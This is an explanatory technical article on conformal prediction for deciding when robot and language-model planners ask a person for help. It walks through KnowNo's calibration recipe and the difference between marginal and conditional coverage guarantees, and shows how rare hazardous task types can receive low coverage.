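# Marginal and conditional coverage in conformal help-seeking for robot and language-model planners

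## How does a planner use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help?

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that puts an error bound on a predictive model's output by returning a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. The set is large enough to contain the correct answer at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90 percent. Since 2023, robotics researchers have used the size of this set to decide when a robot should ask a nearby person for help, because the plans it takes from a large language model will sometimes be wrong. The robot carries out the action if the set contains only one, and asks for help if it contains several.

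KnowNo, a system from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, brought the technique to language-model planners. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) motivates it with the example of a kitchen robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The order does not specify which bowl, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. A language model will produce a plan anyway, often a confident one. Asking about every order would avoid that risk but leave the person doing most of the planning. Ren and colleagues therefore want the robot to achieve a success rate that the user specifies, with as little human help as that rate allows.

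### The steps of KnowNo

KnowNo first prompts the language model to write four different candidate next steps, given a text description of the scene, the order, and a few worked examples. The program then appends a fifth candidate, "an option not listed here". Next, the model receives all five as a multiple-choice question, and KnowNo reads off how probable the model finds each of the letters A to E as the next piece of text. These probabilities serve as the confidences. (The letters are there because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.)

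KnowNo then removes every option whose confidence falls below a threshold, and the remaining options form the prediction set. If exactly one remains, KnowNo sends it to the software that moves the arm. Otherwise, the robot shows the remaining options to a person, who picks the correct one, or halts the robot if the correct one is missing. If the correct choice is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the action.

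Suppose the model gives the metal bowl a confidence of 0.48, the plastic bowl 0.37, and the other options a total of 0.15. A threshold of 0.30 keeps both bowls, so the robot asks for help. A threshold of 0.45 keeps only the metal bowl, so the robot puts it in the microwave. The model's confidences don't show where to set the threshold, because an option with confidence 0.48 need not be correct 48 percent of the time. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) identifies KnowNo's contribution as using the size of the prediction set to give a statistical rule for seeking help, which an uncalibrated confidence threshold would not provide. Ren and colleagues report that earlier language-based planners either did not ask for clarification or relied on extensive prompting to make the model ask.

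### Computing the threshold

KnowNo uses split conformal prediction, which needs a calibration set of example tasks that have known correct actions and were not used to train the model. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks, and labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general recipe, which applies to a planner as follows.

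1. For each of the n calibration tasks, compute a nonconformity score: one minus the confidence that the planner gave to the correct action. A high score means that the planner thought little of the right answer.
2. Choose an error level α, the permitted miss rate, and compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the k-th. Call it q. The threshold is 1 − q.
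4. For a new task, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

Nine calibration tasks are enough to see it work. Here they are in order of score:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the correct action | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Nonconformity score | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

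For a 90 percent target, α is 0.10 and the rank is ⌈10 × 0.90⌉ = 9. The ninth score is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. Both bowls meet the threshold, so the robot asks for help. For an 80 percent target, the rank is 8 and the eighth score is 0.55, so the threshold rises to 0.45. Only the metal bowl meets it, so the robot acts without asking, which is a mistake in this case.

The nine calibration tasks in the example are too few for a 95 percent target. The rank is ⌈10 × 0.95⌉ = 10, and there is no tenth score. The convention is then to set q to infinity, which keeps every option for every task, so the robot always asks for help. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) show in *Safe Task Planning for Language-Instructed Multi-Robot Systems using Conformal Prediction* that the number of calibration tasks, n, must be at least ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The minimum is 9 tasks for a 90 percent target, 19 for 95 percent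 and 99 for 99 percent.

### Why the correct action is in the set 90 percent of the time

The recipe promises marginal coverage:

P(the prediction set contains the correct action) ≥ 1 − α.

"Marginal" means that the probability averages over all the tasks the planner may meet and over the draw of the calibration set. The guarantee requires only that the calibration tasks and the new task be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and KnowNo assumes such draws, though Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability alone is enough.

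The proof takes a few lines. Let s₁ to sₙ be the calibration scores, and let sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new task, meaning one minus the confidence that the planner gives to its correct action. Nobody can compute sₙ₊₁ while the robot is running, because nobody has told the robot which action is correct, but the number exists all the same. The correct action stays in the set exactly when sₙ₊₁ is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. Leaving ties aside, that happens exactly when sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. Shuffling the tasks changes nothing, so the new score is equally likely to occupy each of the n + 1 positions, and

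P(sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) = k / (n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Marques F. (2023) derives the same coverage probability, k / (n + 1), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. Ties can only raise this probability. If k is n + 1, the prediction set includes every option, so coverage is certain.

With nine calibration tasks and α = 0.10, the new task adds a tenth score. The planner loses the correct action only if the new score is the largest of the ten. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of a miss is one in ten. That chance is an average over possible draws of the nine tasks, and for the particular nine scores in the table, the long-run miss rate may be higher or lower. KnowNo calibrates with a lower α to allow for this. More calibration tasks do not raise average coverage much above the target. With 400 tasks and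 α = 0.10, the rank is 361 and average coverage is 361/401, or 90.02 percent.

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the language model, but a poorer model has to ask for help more often to reach the same coverage. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their usual model, PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, which had a marked bias towards the letters D and E. With a target of 85 percent, both models ended up with the correct plan in 87 percent of scenarios, but the robot asked for help in 86 percent of scenarios with GPT-3.5 and 67 percent with PaLM 2.

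However, the coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, which can easily fail when a robot moves to a new home. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) tested this assumption in *ENCP* on simulated agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. When they split one pool of routes at random into calibration and test routes, average coverage came within 0.0017 of the target. When they instead calibrated on buildings that the agents knew from training and tested on unfamiliar ones, coverage stayed above its target in only one of six combinations of agent and dataset.

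### From coverage to finished tasks

A user cares whether the robot puts the right bowl in the microwave, but coverage only concerns whether the planner's list of options includes the right action. Ren and colleagues link coverage to task success by assuming that the person helps faithfully when asked. Under that assumption, a single-step task has three possible outcomes.

- The set holds only the correct action. The robot performs it.
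- The set holds the correct action and others. The robot asks, and the person picks the correct one.
- The set lacks the correct action. The task fails.

The robot succeeds in the first two cases, which together are exactly the tasks where the set contains the correct action. So if coverage is at least 1 − α, the task-completion rate is also at least 1 − α.

The third case includes two very different kinds of failure. If several wrong options remain, or none, the person finds no correct action to choose and stops the robot, which delays the task. If exactly one wrong option remains, the robot acts on it without asking, which is a silent error. For example, if the model had given the metal bowl 0.75 and the plastic bowl 0.15, the threshold of 0.30 would have kept only the metal bowl. Both kinds of failure count as one miss under the guarantee, even though one only halts the robot and the other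 could start a fire in the microwave.

It also depends on things outside the planner. The person has to choose correctly, the text description has to list the objects actually present, and the arm has to be able to carry out the plan. Ren and colleagues list all three as limitations, and their kitchen experiment suggests how much the last one matters. With a target of 85 percent, KnowNo arrived at a correct plan in 87 percent of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76 percent.

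KnowNo's second aim, to ask for little help, is less well supported than its first. If the model's confidences were the true probabilities, no other method with the same coverage would produce smaller sets on average, but language models meet that condition approximately at best. A small average set size also does not guarantee a low help rate, the share of tasks on which the planner asks, because the planner interrupts the person once whether the set contains two options or five. Ren and colleagues leave minimising interruptions to future work.

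### Tasks with several steps

Many orders take more than one action, and the single-step proof does not apply to them. What the robot sees at the third step depends on what it did at the second, so the steps of one task are not exchangeable. Even if each step had 90 percent coverage, all three sets in a three-step task would contain the correct action only 73 percent of the time if misses were independent, and 70 percent if no task had more than one miss.

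KnowNo gets around both difficulties by treating the whole task as one data point. The score of a calibration task becomes one minus the lowest confidence that the planner gave to the correct action at any step:

s = 1 − min over steps t of (confidence in the correct action at step t).

A task whose correct actions received 0.90, 0.60 and 0.85 has a score of 0.40, like the seventh task in the table. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, because whole tasks are exchangeable even when the steps within them are not.

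The score is based on the lowest confidence across the entire task, but a running robot has seen only the steps so far. It can still apply the same threshold at each step without knowing the later ones, because the lowest confidence meets the threshold exactly when every confidence does. Together, the sets it builds are equivalent to the set it would have built if it had seen the full task. The probability that every correct action is in the set for its step is therefore at least 1 − α.

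Ren and colleagues also have to show that their guarantee holds for a robot in use, because they built the calibration sequences by taking the correct action at every earlier step. A robot in use follows such a path as long as each set contains the correct action and the person answers correctly. The first set that omits the correct action takes the robot off the path, but the task already counts as a failure at that point, and the bound on failures includes it.

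Scoring whole tasks makes the planner cautious, because a single hard step determines a task's score and so lowers the threshold for all steps. In a KnowNo experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's partly unstated preferences. The system planned correctly in 76 percent of 50 trials, against a target of 75 percent. It asked for help at 58 percent of the steps, and at least once in 92 percent of the trials.

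Wang and colleagues extended the scheme to teams of robots in a planner called S-ATLAS. The robots' actions are chosen in turn, each based on the earlier choices, so a mission with N robots and H time steps becomes one sequence of N × H decisions. The lowest confidence over that sequence gives the score. Each robot still has its own prediction set, so the user can see which robot needs help. The mission-success guarantee again depends on faithful help and error-free execution.

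### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Later planners have mostly kept this construction and changed what goes into it. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tunes the language model, because developers train language models without regard to prediction sets, which makes the sets larger than they need to be. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective when the correct action and a rival action both clear the threshold, since the robot then asks for help even though the correct action is in the prediction set. Because the threshold depends on the model, the training procedure periodically recomputes it from a calibration set.

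The CoFineLLM experiments tested a small model, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, on errands in a simulated grid world with six possible actions and a 95 percent coverage target. Before fine-tuning, the prediction set always contained all six actions, so coverage was 100 percent but the planner asked for help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the help rate to 12.7 percent of steps, and CoFineLLM reduced it to 9.7 percent. The share of missions that needed no help was 41.2 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 49.8 percent with CoFineLLM. Coverage was 98.7 percent under both methods.

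The guarantee is the same as in KnowNo and S-ATLAS. With probability at least 1 − α, the prediction sets contain the correct action at every step of the plan. Fine-tuning doesn't change this guarantee, as long as the tasks used to set the final threshold were not used for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues allow for a separate calibration set at deployment. Feliren and colleagues, who also train one version of their score, state that fitting and calibrating on the same data would invalidate the proof.

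Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, object that KnowNo assumes the robot can execute any plan it picks. In their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, the options are motions that the robot's control policy has proposed, plus "none of the above". A learned simulator predicts the outcome of each motion, a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, and the same kind of model then judges which description fits the instruction. If the prediction set holds a single motion, the robot executes it. If it holds several options, the robot asks a question in words. If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements by hand and later trains on the corrections.

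Yuan and colleagues also change the score, which changes what the method guarantees. Suppose a robot is told to "move the cup to a bin" and there are two bins on the table, both acceptable, with confidences of 0.60 and 0.30. KnowNo scores the task by the acceptable option with the highest confidence, which gives 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, and guarantees that this option will be in the set. Yuan and colleagues use the acceptable option with the lowest confidence, which gives 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and guarantee that the set will contain all acceptable options. This stricter score lowers the confidence threshold for including an option, so the robot asks more questions. They want the extra questions because a robot whose set contains only one of the two acceptable bins will act on a guess about which one the person had in mind.

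The paper's theorem guarantees that each time the system consults the judging model, the set contains every acceptable option with probability at least 1 − α. The proof gives a stronger guarantee that covers all the consultations at once, because it bounds the worst score over the whole task. The result assumes that the simulated outcomes match reality and that the descriptions are accurate and complete. With 80 calibration examples and a target of 85 percent, the robot reached 85 percent success at placing a cup, after clarifying questions and retraining. It fell slightly short of the target at inserting a block into a hole, where contact is harder to simulate.

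The navigation method of Feliren and colleagues belongs to the same family. It adjusts each step's score for the agent's overall confidence and uses the highest adjusted score on a route as that route's score. For routes the agent travels unaided, it guarantees that all correct actions along a route lie in their prediction sets with probability at least 1 − α. Once a person helps, the agent sees things it would not otherwise have seen, and Feliren and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to assisted routes. KnowNo avoids this problem by calibrating along the path that correct help would produce. In the navigation simulations, help still raised one agent's success rate from 71.2 percent to 98.8 percent when it asked at every set with more than one action, at an ask rate of 68.7 percent.

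A robot can also decide when to ask for help without using prediction sets. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) train a predictor of how far the robot's next movement will stray from an expert's. The robot asks for help whenever the prediction exceeds a limit. To choose the limit, they run every calibration task from start to finish under each candidate value and count the failures. A candidate passes if a robot whose true failure rate equalled the permitted rate would be unlikely to fail so few times, with a correction for testing many candidates. They then choose the passing limit under which the robot asks least often.

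This requires more data than the conformal rank does. A robot that fails 10 percent of the time would still complete nine tasks without a failure 39 percent of the time, so nine successes are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent. Ruling out a 10 percent failure rate at the 5 percent level takes 29 tasks without a failure, even with only one candidate limit to test. In return, the guarantee covers failed tasks directly, including failures of execution. With high probability over the draw of the calibration tasks, the chosen limit keeps the failure rate, averaged over all tasks, at or below the permitted level.

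## What is the 90 percent an average over?

A planner's coverage depends on which example tasks end up in the calibration set and which task the robot meets next, both of which are random. Marginal coverage averages over the two, so a planner with 90 percent marginal coverage can still fall below 90 percent with some calibration sets, on some kinds of task, or both.

The nine-task example shows how much the calibration set can matter. Its hardest task had a confidence of 0.30, which became the threshold for the 90 percent target. Suppose the engineers had happened to draw an easier task in its place, with a confidence of 0.50. The hardest of the nine would then have had a confidence of 0.45, which would have become the threshold. At that threshold, the robot would heat the metal bowl without asking, even though the calibration recipe and the target were the same.

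If 1,000 engineers each draw nine calibration tasks, compute a threshold and try it on one new task, on average 900 of them will find the correct action in the prediction set, which is all that marginal coverage means. In practice, a robot's engineers calibrate once and the robot applies the same threshold to thousands of tasks, so a bad draw of calibration tasks affects all of them.

The 90 percent applies to each new task even if the calibration set stays the same, but the misses are then not independent. With nine calibration tasks, the chance of a miss on the first new task is 10 percent. After a miss, the chance of another on the next task rises to 2/11, or 18 percent, because the first miss is a sign that the threshold is too high. With 400 calibration tasks, the chance rises only from 9.98 percent to 10.2 percent. Several robotics papers go slightly too far in concluding that the marginal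 guarantee calls for a new calibration set for each new task. They include *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), on robot navigation, and *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024), which builds on KnowNo.

### Coverage for one calibration set

We can calculate how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another without knowing anything about the planner. For any score s, let F(s) be the share of all possible tasks that score s or lower. A robot with cutoff q keeps the correct action only on tasks that score at most q, so its long-run coverage is F(q). If the n calibration tasks are independent draws and no scores tie, applying F to their scores gives n independent random numbers uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The cutoff q is the k-th smallest score, so coverage is the k-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1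 − k.

With nine calibration tasks and α = 0.10, k is 9, so coverage is the largest of nine independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It falls below 90 percent only if all nine do, which happens with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. About one calibration set in a hundred gives coverage below 60 percent.

More calibration tasks narrow the spread in coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000, which typically puts coverage between 88 and 92 percent. An engineer who tests a robot will see more variation, because the test tasks are also a random sample. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* gives the exact distribution for a finite batch of new tasks. With 400 calibration tasks and 200 test tasks, the standard deviation of the measured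 coverage is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points from the random choice of calibration tasks alone.

The calculation needs independent draws, but marginal coverage needs only exchangeability, a difference that Angelopoulos and colleagues stress. Suppose only ten tasks exist, and an engineer shuffles them, calibrates on nine and tests on the tenth. Marginal coverage is 90 percent. But the nine calibration tasks determine which task is left over, so coverage for any particular calibration set is either 0 or 100 percent.

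### KnowNo's guarantee for 400 calibration tasks

Ren and colleagues use the Beta distribution to get a guarantee for the calibration set they actually drew. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set,

With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of n calibration examples, P(the prediction set contains the correct action, given the calibration set) ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; n + 1 − v, v), where v = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, α is the target error rate (0.1 for 90 percent coverage), and Beta⁻¹(δ; a, b) is the δ-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b.

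The brackets mean rounding down, and n + 1 − v equals the rank k. Beta⁻¹(δ; a, b) is the value that a Beta-distributed number with parameters a and b falls below with probability δ. KnowNo uses 400 calibration tasks and a δ of 0.01, so the guarantee holds for 99 percent of calibration sets. Liang and colleagues keep both settings.

At α = 0.10, v is 40 and the rank is 361. The Beta distribution with parameters 361 and 40 has its 1 percent point at 0.8626. So coverage falls below about 86 percent for one calibration set in a hundred, and below 90 percent for 47.6 percent of them. An engineer who wants at least 90 percent coverage with 99 percent confidence has to calibrate with a lower α:

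| α used for calibration | v | Rank of the cutoff score | Average coverage | Coverage that 99% of calibration sets reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 40 | 361 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| 0.070 | 28 | 373 | 93.0% | 89.75% |
| 0.068 | 27 | 374 | 93.3% | 90.05% |

An α of 0.07 narrowly misses the requirement, because it gives a 1.5 percent chance of coverage below 90 percent, above the 1 percent allowed. Any α from 27/401 (about 0.0673) up to, but not including, 28/401 (about 0.0698) gives v = 27 and meets the requirement.

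This lowers the threshold, which keeps more options and makes the robot ask more often. A cruder formula would lower it further. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) describes a controller that also needs a guarantee for one fixed calibration set, because it uses the same set throughout a drive. The paper raises the coverage target by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. For 400 tasks and δ = 0.01, this margin is 0.076, so the engineer would have to calibrate at α = 0.024, with average coverage of nearly 98 percent, to secure the same 90 percent floor.

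With too few calibration tasks, no useful threshold meets the requirement. Even if the threshold is set at the highest calibration score, coverage falls below 90 percent with probability 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of calibration tasks. That probability first drops below 1 percent at 44 tasks, whereas nine tasks are enough for a marginal guarantee of 90 percent.

### What "conditional" can mean

Ren and colleagues call their guarantee "dataset-conditional", Angelopoulos and colleagues write "training-conditional", and *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses "calibration conditional". All three terms mean that the calibration set is fixed. Statisticians usually use "conditional coverage" on its own to mean coverage with the task fixed, which none of these terms implies.

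The standard classification of these guarantees comes from *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2018; conference version 2012). A guarantee can condition on the calibration set D, the task X as the planner sees it, the correct action Y, or any combination of these. The table lists the main cases, along with coverage by task type, and uses C(X) for the prediction set.

| Guarantee | Probability that must be at least 1 − α | What it still averages over |
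|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y ∈ C(X)) | Calibration sets and tasks |
| Calibration-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) given D), for all but a share δ of calibration sets | Tasks |
| Conditional on the task | P(Y ∈ C(X) given X = x), for every task x | Calibration sets, and whatever the person might mean by x |
| Conditional on the correct action | P(Y ∈ C(X) given Y = y), for every action y | Calibration sets, and the tasks for which y is correct |
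| Group-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) given that X is of type g), for every type g on a list | Calibration sets, and the tasks of type g |

Coverage over a broad class of tasks is a weighted average of the coverage over its parts. The whole reaches 90 percent if every part does, but it can also reach 90 percent when some parts fall short. Coverage for every task therefore implies coverage for every task type, which implies marginal coverage. Coverage for every correct action also implies marginal coverage.

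A planner can reach 90 percent coverage on every task and still fall short for some correct actions. Suppose 92 percent of people who say "place the bowl in the microwave" mean the plastic bowl and 8 percent mean a metal one that is safe to heat. A planner that keeps only the plastic bowl as an option has 92 percent coverage for this order, but none when the metal bowl is correct. A planner can also reach 90 percent coverage for every correct action and still fall short on some tasks. For example, it could cover 95 percent of the tasks whose correct action is to heat the plastic bowl, but miss every one in which the person worded the order oddly.

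*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) conditions its guarantee on an outcome in this way. A language model rewrites the instructions for a robot's control policy, which sometimes makes the robot perform worse. To decide when to leave the instructions alone, the method computes a threshold from only the calibration examples in which rewriting did harm. The permitted error rate then applies to harmful cases rather than to harmful and harmless cases together. The guarantee does not give the chance of harm once the system has decided to rewrite, because that also depends on how common harmful cases are.

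The calibration-conditional guarantee almost implies the marginal one. If 99 percent of calibration sets give at least 90 percent coverage, average coverage is at least 0.99 × 0.90, or 89.1 percent. KnowNo's method averages 93.3 percent in the example. But the calibration-conditional guarantee does not guarantee coverage for any particular task or type. A guarantee for every task does not imply the calibration-conditional one either, because it still averages over calibration sets.

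Of these, a user would most want conditional coverage for every task, but Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee it when the possible tasks are too varied for any exact task to recur. Planners in use have much weaker guarantees. Wang and colleagues state the marginal guarantee for CoFineLLM. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) offers an optional calibration-conditional guarantee, which it describes as holding for a fixed calibration set "across environments", so the robot could still do badly in one particular building.

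### A lucky calibration set and a badly served task type

Vovk's experiment with a spam filter shows both problems. The filter had a permitted error rate of 5 percent, 999 calibration messages and 1,000 test messages. Across eight random splits of the data, the overall error rate ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 percent, partly because of luck in the calibration set. In every split, the error rate was higher on spam (9.1 percent on average) than on genuine email (3.6 percent). Even in the split with the lowest overall rate, 4.1 percent, the error rate on spam was 6.8 percent, which is above the permitted rate.

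The same can happen to a planner with KnowNo's correction. Suppose 5 percent of tasks involve a hazard, and the language model tends to give the correct action low confidence in them. With the cutoff at the 374th of 400 scores, the planner might cover 96 percent of ordinary tasks and 42 percent of hazardous ones. Overall coverage is then 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 42 = 93.3 percent, above the 90 percent floor. The calibration-conditional guarantee holds, although the planner's prediction sets omit the correct action in 58 percent of hazardous tasks.

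More calibration data would not close this gap. As the calibration set grows, the threshold settles at a fixed value and overall coverage settles at its target. Coverage of hazardous tasks settles at whatever level that threshold gives, and it remains low even after the random variation from sampling is gone. Calibrating at 0.068 instead of 0.10 lowers the threshold for every task, so it may cover some hazardous tasks that were previously missed, but it does not guarantee a minimum level of coverage for them.

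### The fleet operator and the household

Whether the marginal guarantee is enough depends on whose tasks are averaged. A company that runs thousands of robots may mainly want to know what share of all their tasks will go wrong. If it calibrates once and copies the threshold to every robot, one unlucky calibration sample affects the whole fleet, so the calibration-conditional guarantee is the right one. If it calibrates each robot on a separate sample from the same mix of tasks, good and bad samples largely cancel out across the fleet, and the marginal guarantee is enough for this purpose.

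A household's coverage can differ widely from the fleet's average. Suppose a household uses its robot mostly at the stove and the microwave, so that 80 percent of its tasks involve a hazard. With the coverage rates above, the planner keeps the correct action in 0.80 × 42 + 0.20 × 96 = 52.8 percent of this household's tasks. The operator can truthfully report the fleet's average of 93.3 percent for the same robot with the same threshold. Vovk gives a similar example of a predictor that errs for 10 percent of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could object to calling its error rate 5 percent.

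The family could calibrate the robot on its own tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest something similar, where a robot collects calibration examples from the person it will work for. The 90 percent would then be an average over that home's tasks, a large share of which are hazardous, and the threshold would fall to account for them. Calibrating at home would not solve the original problem for a family that rarely cooks, because hazardous tasks would again be a small part of the average.

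## How far can coverage fall on a rare type of task?

The 42 percent coverage on that household's hazardous tasks was invented. A 90 percent marginal guarantee would also have allowed zero coverage on them.

Suppose that a share p of all tasks belongs to one type, such as tasks that involve a hazard. The misses on that type are some of the planner's misses, and the marginal guarantee limits all its misses together to a share α of tasks. Therefore

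p × (miss rate on the type) ≤ α,

and dividing by p gives a floor:

coverage on the type ≥ 1 − α/p.

If the type is no more common than α, the floor is zero. *SAGE-CP* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) proves this bound and shows that the marginal guarantee alone cannot give a better one. For every α and p, some method of building prediction sets keeps the guarantee while its coverage on the type equals the floor. With α = 0.10, the floors are as follows.

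| Share of tasks that belong to the type | Lowest coverage the guarantee permits on the type | Coverage on all other tasks in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 0% | 94.7% |

A conformal planner can reach the floor in ordinary operation. At α = 0.10, the threshold excludes the 10 percent of tasks in which the planner gave the correct action the least confidence. If the hazardous tasks are exactly the 20 percent with the lowest confidence in the correct action, half of them fall below the threshold. If they are exactly the lowest 10 percent, all of them do.

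The same arithmetic applies to a single calibration set if we replace α with that set's long-run miss rate. KnowNo's calibration-conditional guarantee therefore ensures the same lower bound on the rare type's coverage for 99 percent of calibration sets, but does not raise it.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95 percent of patients on average but for none of those under 25. By the bound, this can happen only if patients under 25 are at most 5 percent of the total.

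### KnowNo's kitchen test

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with requests drawn evenly from seven types. Two types have a single clear answer, which the person either names ("Bring me a Coke") or describes. Two have several acceptable answers, such as a request for a cola when both Coke and Pepsi will do. One type leaves a location open, such as which drawer to use, and another requires the robot to work out what "it" refers to. The last type is unsafe, such as "Place the bowl on the stove, please" when one of the bowls is plastic.

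The target was 85 percent, so α is 0.15. Unsafe orders make up one seventh of the total, or 14.3 percent, which is just under α. The guarantee could therefore hold even if coverage on unsafe orders were zero.

The guarantee permits zero coverage on unsafe orders, but Ren and colleagues did not observe this. Only an unusual planner would produce it, because the other six types would then need average coverage of 99.2 percent to bring the total up to 85 percent.

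KnowNo's cautious calibration also helps a little. To get at least 85 percent coverage for 99 percent of calibration sets of 400 tasks, the engineers have to calibrate at an α of about 0.11, which gives average coverage of 89 percent. Unsafe orders are one seventh of the tasks, or about 14 percent, so even if all of the 11 percent of tasks missed were unsafe orders, coverage on unsafe orders would still be about 23 percent, averaged over calibration sets. This floor depends on how common unsafe orders are. The engineers chose the even mix of seven types for the experiment, and if fewer than about one order in nine were unsafe, the floor would be zero again.

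KnowNo arrived at a correct plan in 87 percent of trials overall, but only a count by type could show how well it handled the unsafe orders. If one seventh of the trials involved unsafe orders, the overall figure is equally compatible with 87 percent on every type and with 9 percent on unsafe orders and 100 percent on the rest.

### How one threshold can fail hazardous tasks

The bound gives the worst case, but it doesn't show how an ordinary planner might do badly. As an example, suppose an invented planner always chooses between two options, one correct and one wrong, with confidences that add up to 1. Routine tasks make up 95 percent of its work and hazardous tasks 5 percent. On most hazardous tasks, it is confident in the wrong option.

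| Confidence in the correct option | Confidence in the wrong option | Share of routine tasks | Share of hazardous tasks | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 75% | 20% | 72.25% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 10% | 8% | 9.90% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 8% | 7% | 7.95% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 6% | 55% | 8.45% |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 1% | 10% | 1.45% |

Suppose the engineers know these percentages exactly, so the choice of threshold doesn't depend on which tasks happen to be in the calibration sample. They need the highest threshold that keeps the correct option in at least 90 percent of all tasks. A threshold of 0.70 keeps it in only 82.15 percent, while 0.40 keeps it in 90.1 percent, so they choose 0.40.

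In the first two rows of the table, only the correct option meets the threshold, and the robot acts correctly. In the third row, both options meet it and the robot asks. In the last two rows, only the wrong option meets it, so the robot carries out the wrong action without asking.

| Outcome at a threshold of 0.40 | Routine tasks | Hazardous tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, correctly | 85% | 28% | 82.15% |
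| Asks, and the person picks the correct option | 8% | 7% | 7.95% |
| Acts alone, wrongly (silent error) | 7% | 65% | 9.90% |
| Coverage (the first two rows together) | 93% | 35% | 90.10% |

The planner meets its 90 percent target overall, yet it gets 65 percent of hazardous tasks wrong without asking. In 10,000 tasks, it would make 665 such errors on the 9,500 routine tasks and 325, about a third of the total, on the 500 hazardous ones.

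Routine tasks are so common that 3 points of extra coverage on them outweigh a shortfall of 55 points on hazardous ones.

The low coverage doesn't show up in the help rate either. The robot asks for help on about 7 percent of hazardous tasks and 8 percent of routine ones. An engineer who tried the planner on 200 new tasks would expect about 20 misses, which is what the target allows. The engineer would have to sort the misses by task type to notice that six or seven came from just ten hazardous tasks.

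In this example, the hazardous tasks have no effect on the threshold. If the engineers left them out of the calibration set, the threshold would still be 0.40, because a threshold of 0.70 covers only 85 percent of routine tasks. But if hazardous tasks were half of the total, a threshold of 0.40 would cover only 64 percent of all tasks. The engineers would have to lower it to 0.10, which would raise coverage on hazardous tasks to 90 percent.

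Rarity alone does not lower coverage, though. If the planner's confidences had the same distribution on hazardous and routine tasks, coverage would be 93 percent on both, however rare the hazardous tasks were. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the same point in general terms: a single threshold may give every group nearly equal coverage if their scores have similar distributions, but can give very unequal coverage if they don't. Coverage can fall on a rare type of task when the planner also tends to give low confidence to the correct actions for that type. Akhtar and Tanveer found this combination in real image classifiers, with coverage on some groups of images far below a 90 percent average.

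A high enough average can guarantee coverage on rare types, but it makes the prediction sets very large. To guarantee a miss rate of at most α on every type with a share of at least p, the overall miss rate must be at most α × p. Barber and colleagues prove this version of the bound too, but call the solution unsatisfactory for that reason. For 90 percent coverage on a type with a 5 percent share, the average has to be 99.5 percent, which takes at least 199 calibration tasks. The invented planner would need a threshold of 0.02. Both options meet that threshold on every task, so the robot would ask for help every time. A separate threshold for hazardous tasks would let it act alone on routine ones.

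### Silent errors and halted tasks

All the misses in the example are silent errors because there are only two options. If the correct option has a confidence below 0.40, the wrong one has more than 0.60, so it is the only one left.

In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) study this situation for two-label classifiers that answer only when the prediction set holds exactly one label. Because a set with both labels always contains the correct one, every miss is either an empty set or a wrong answer. They point out that the error rate among the answers given is therefore the miss rate minus the share of empty sets, all divided by the share of sets with one label, rather than α.

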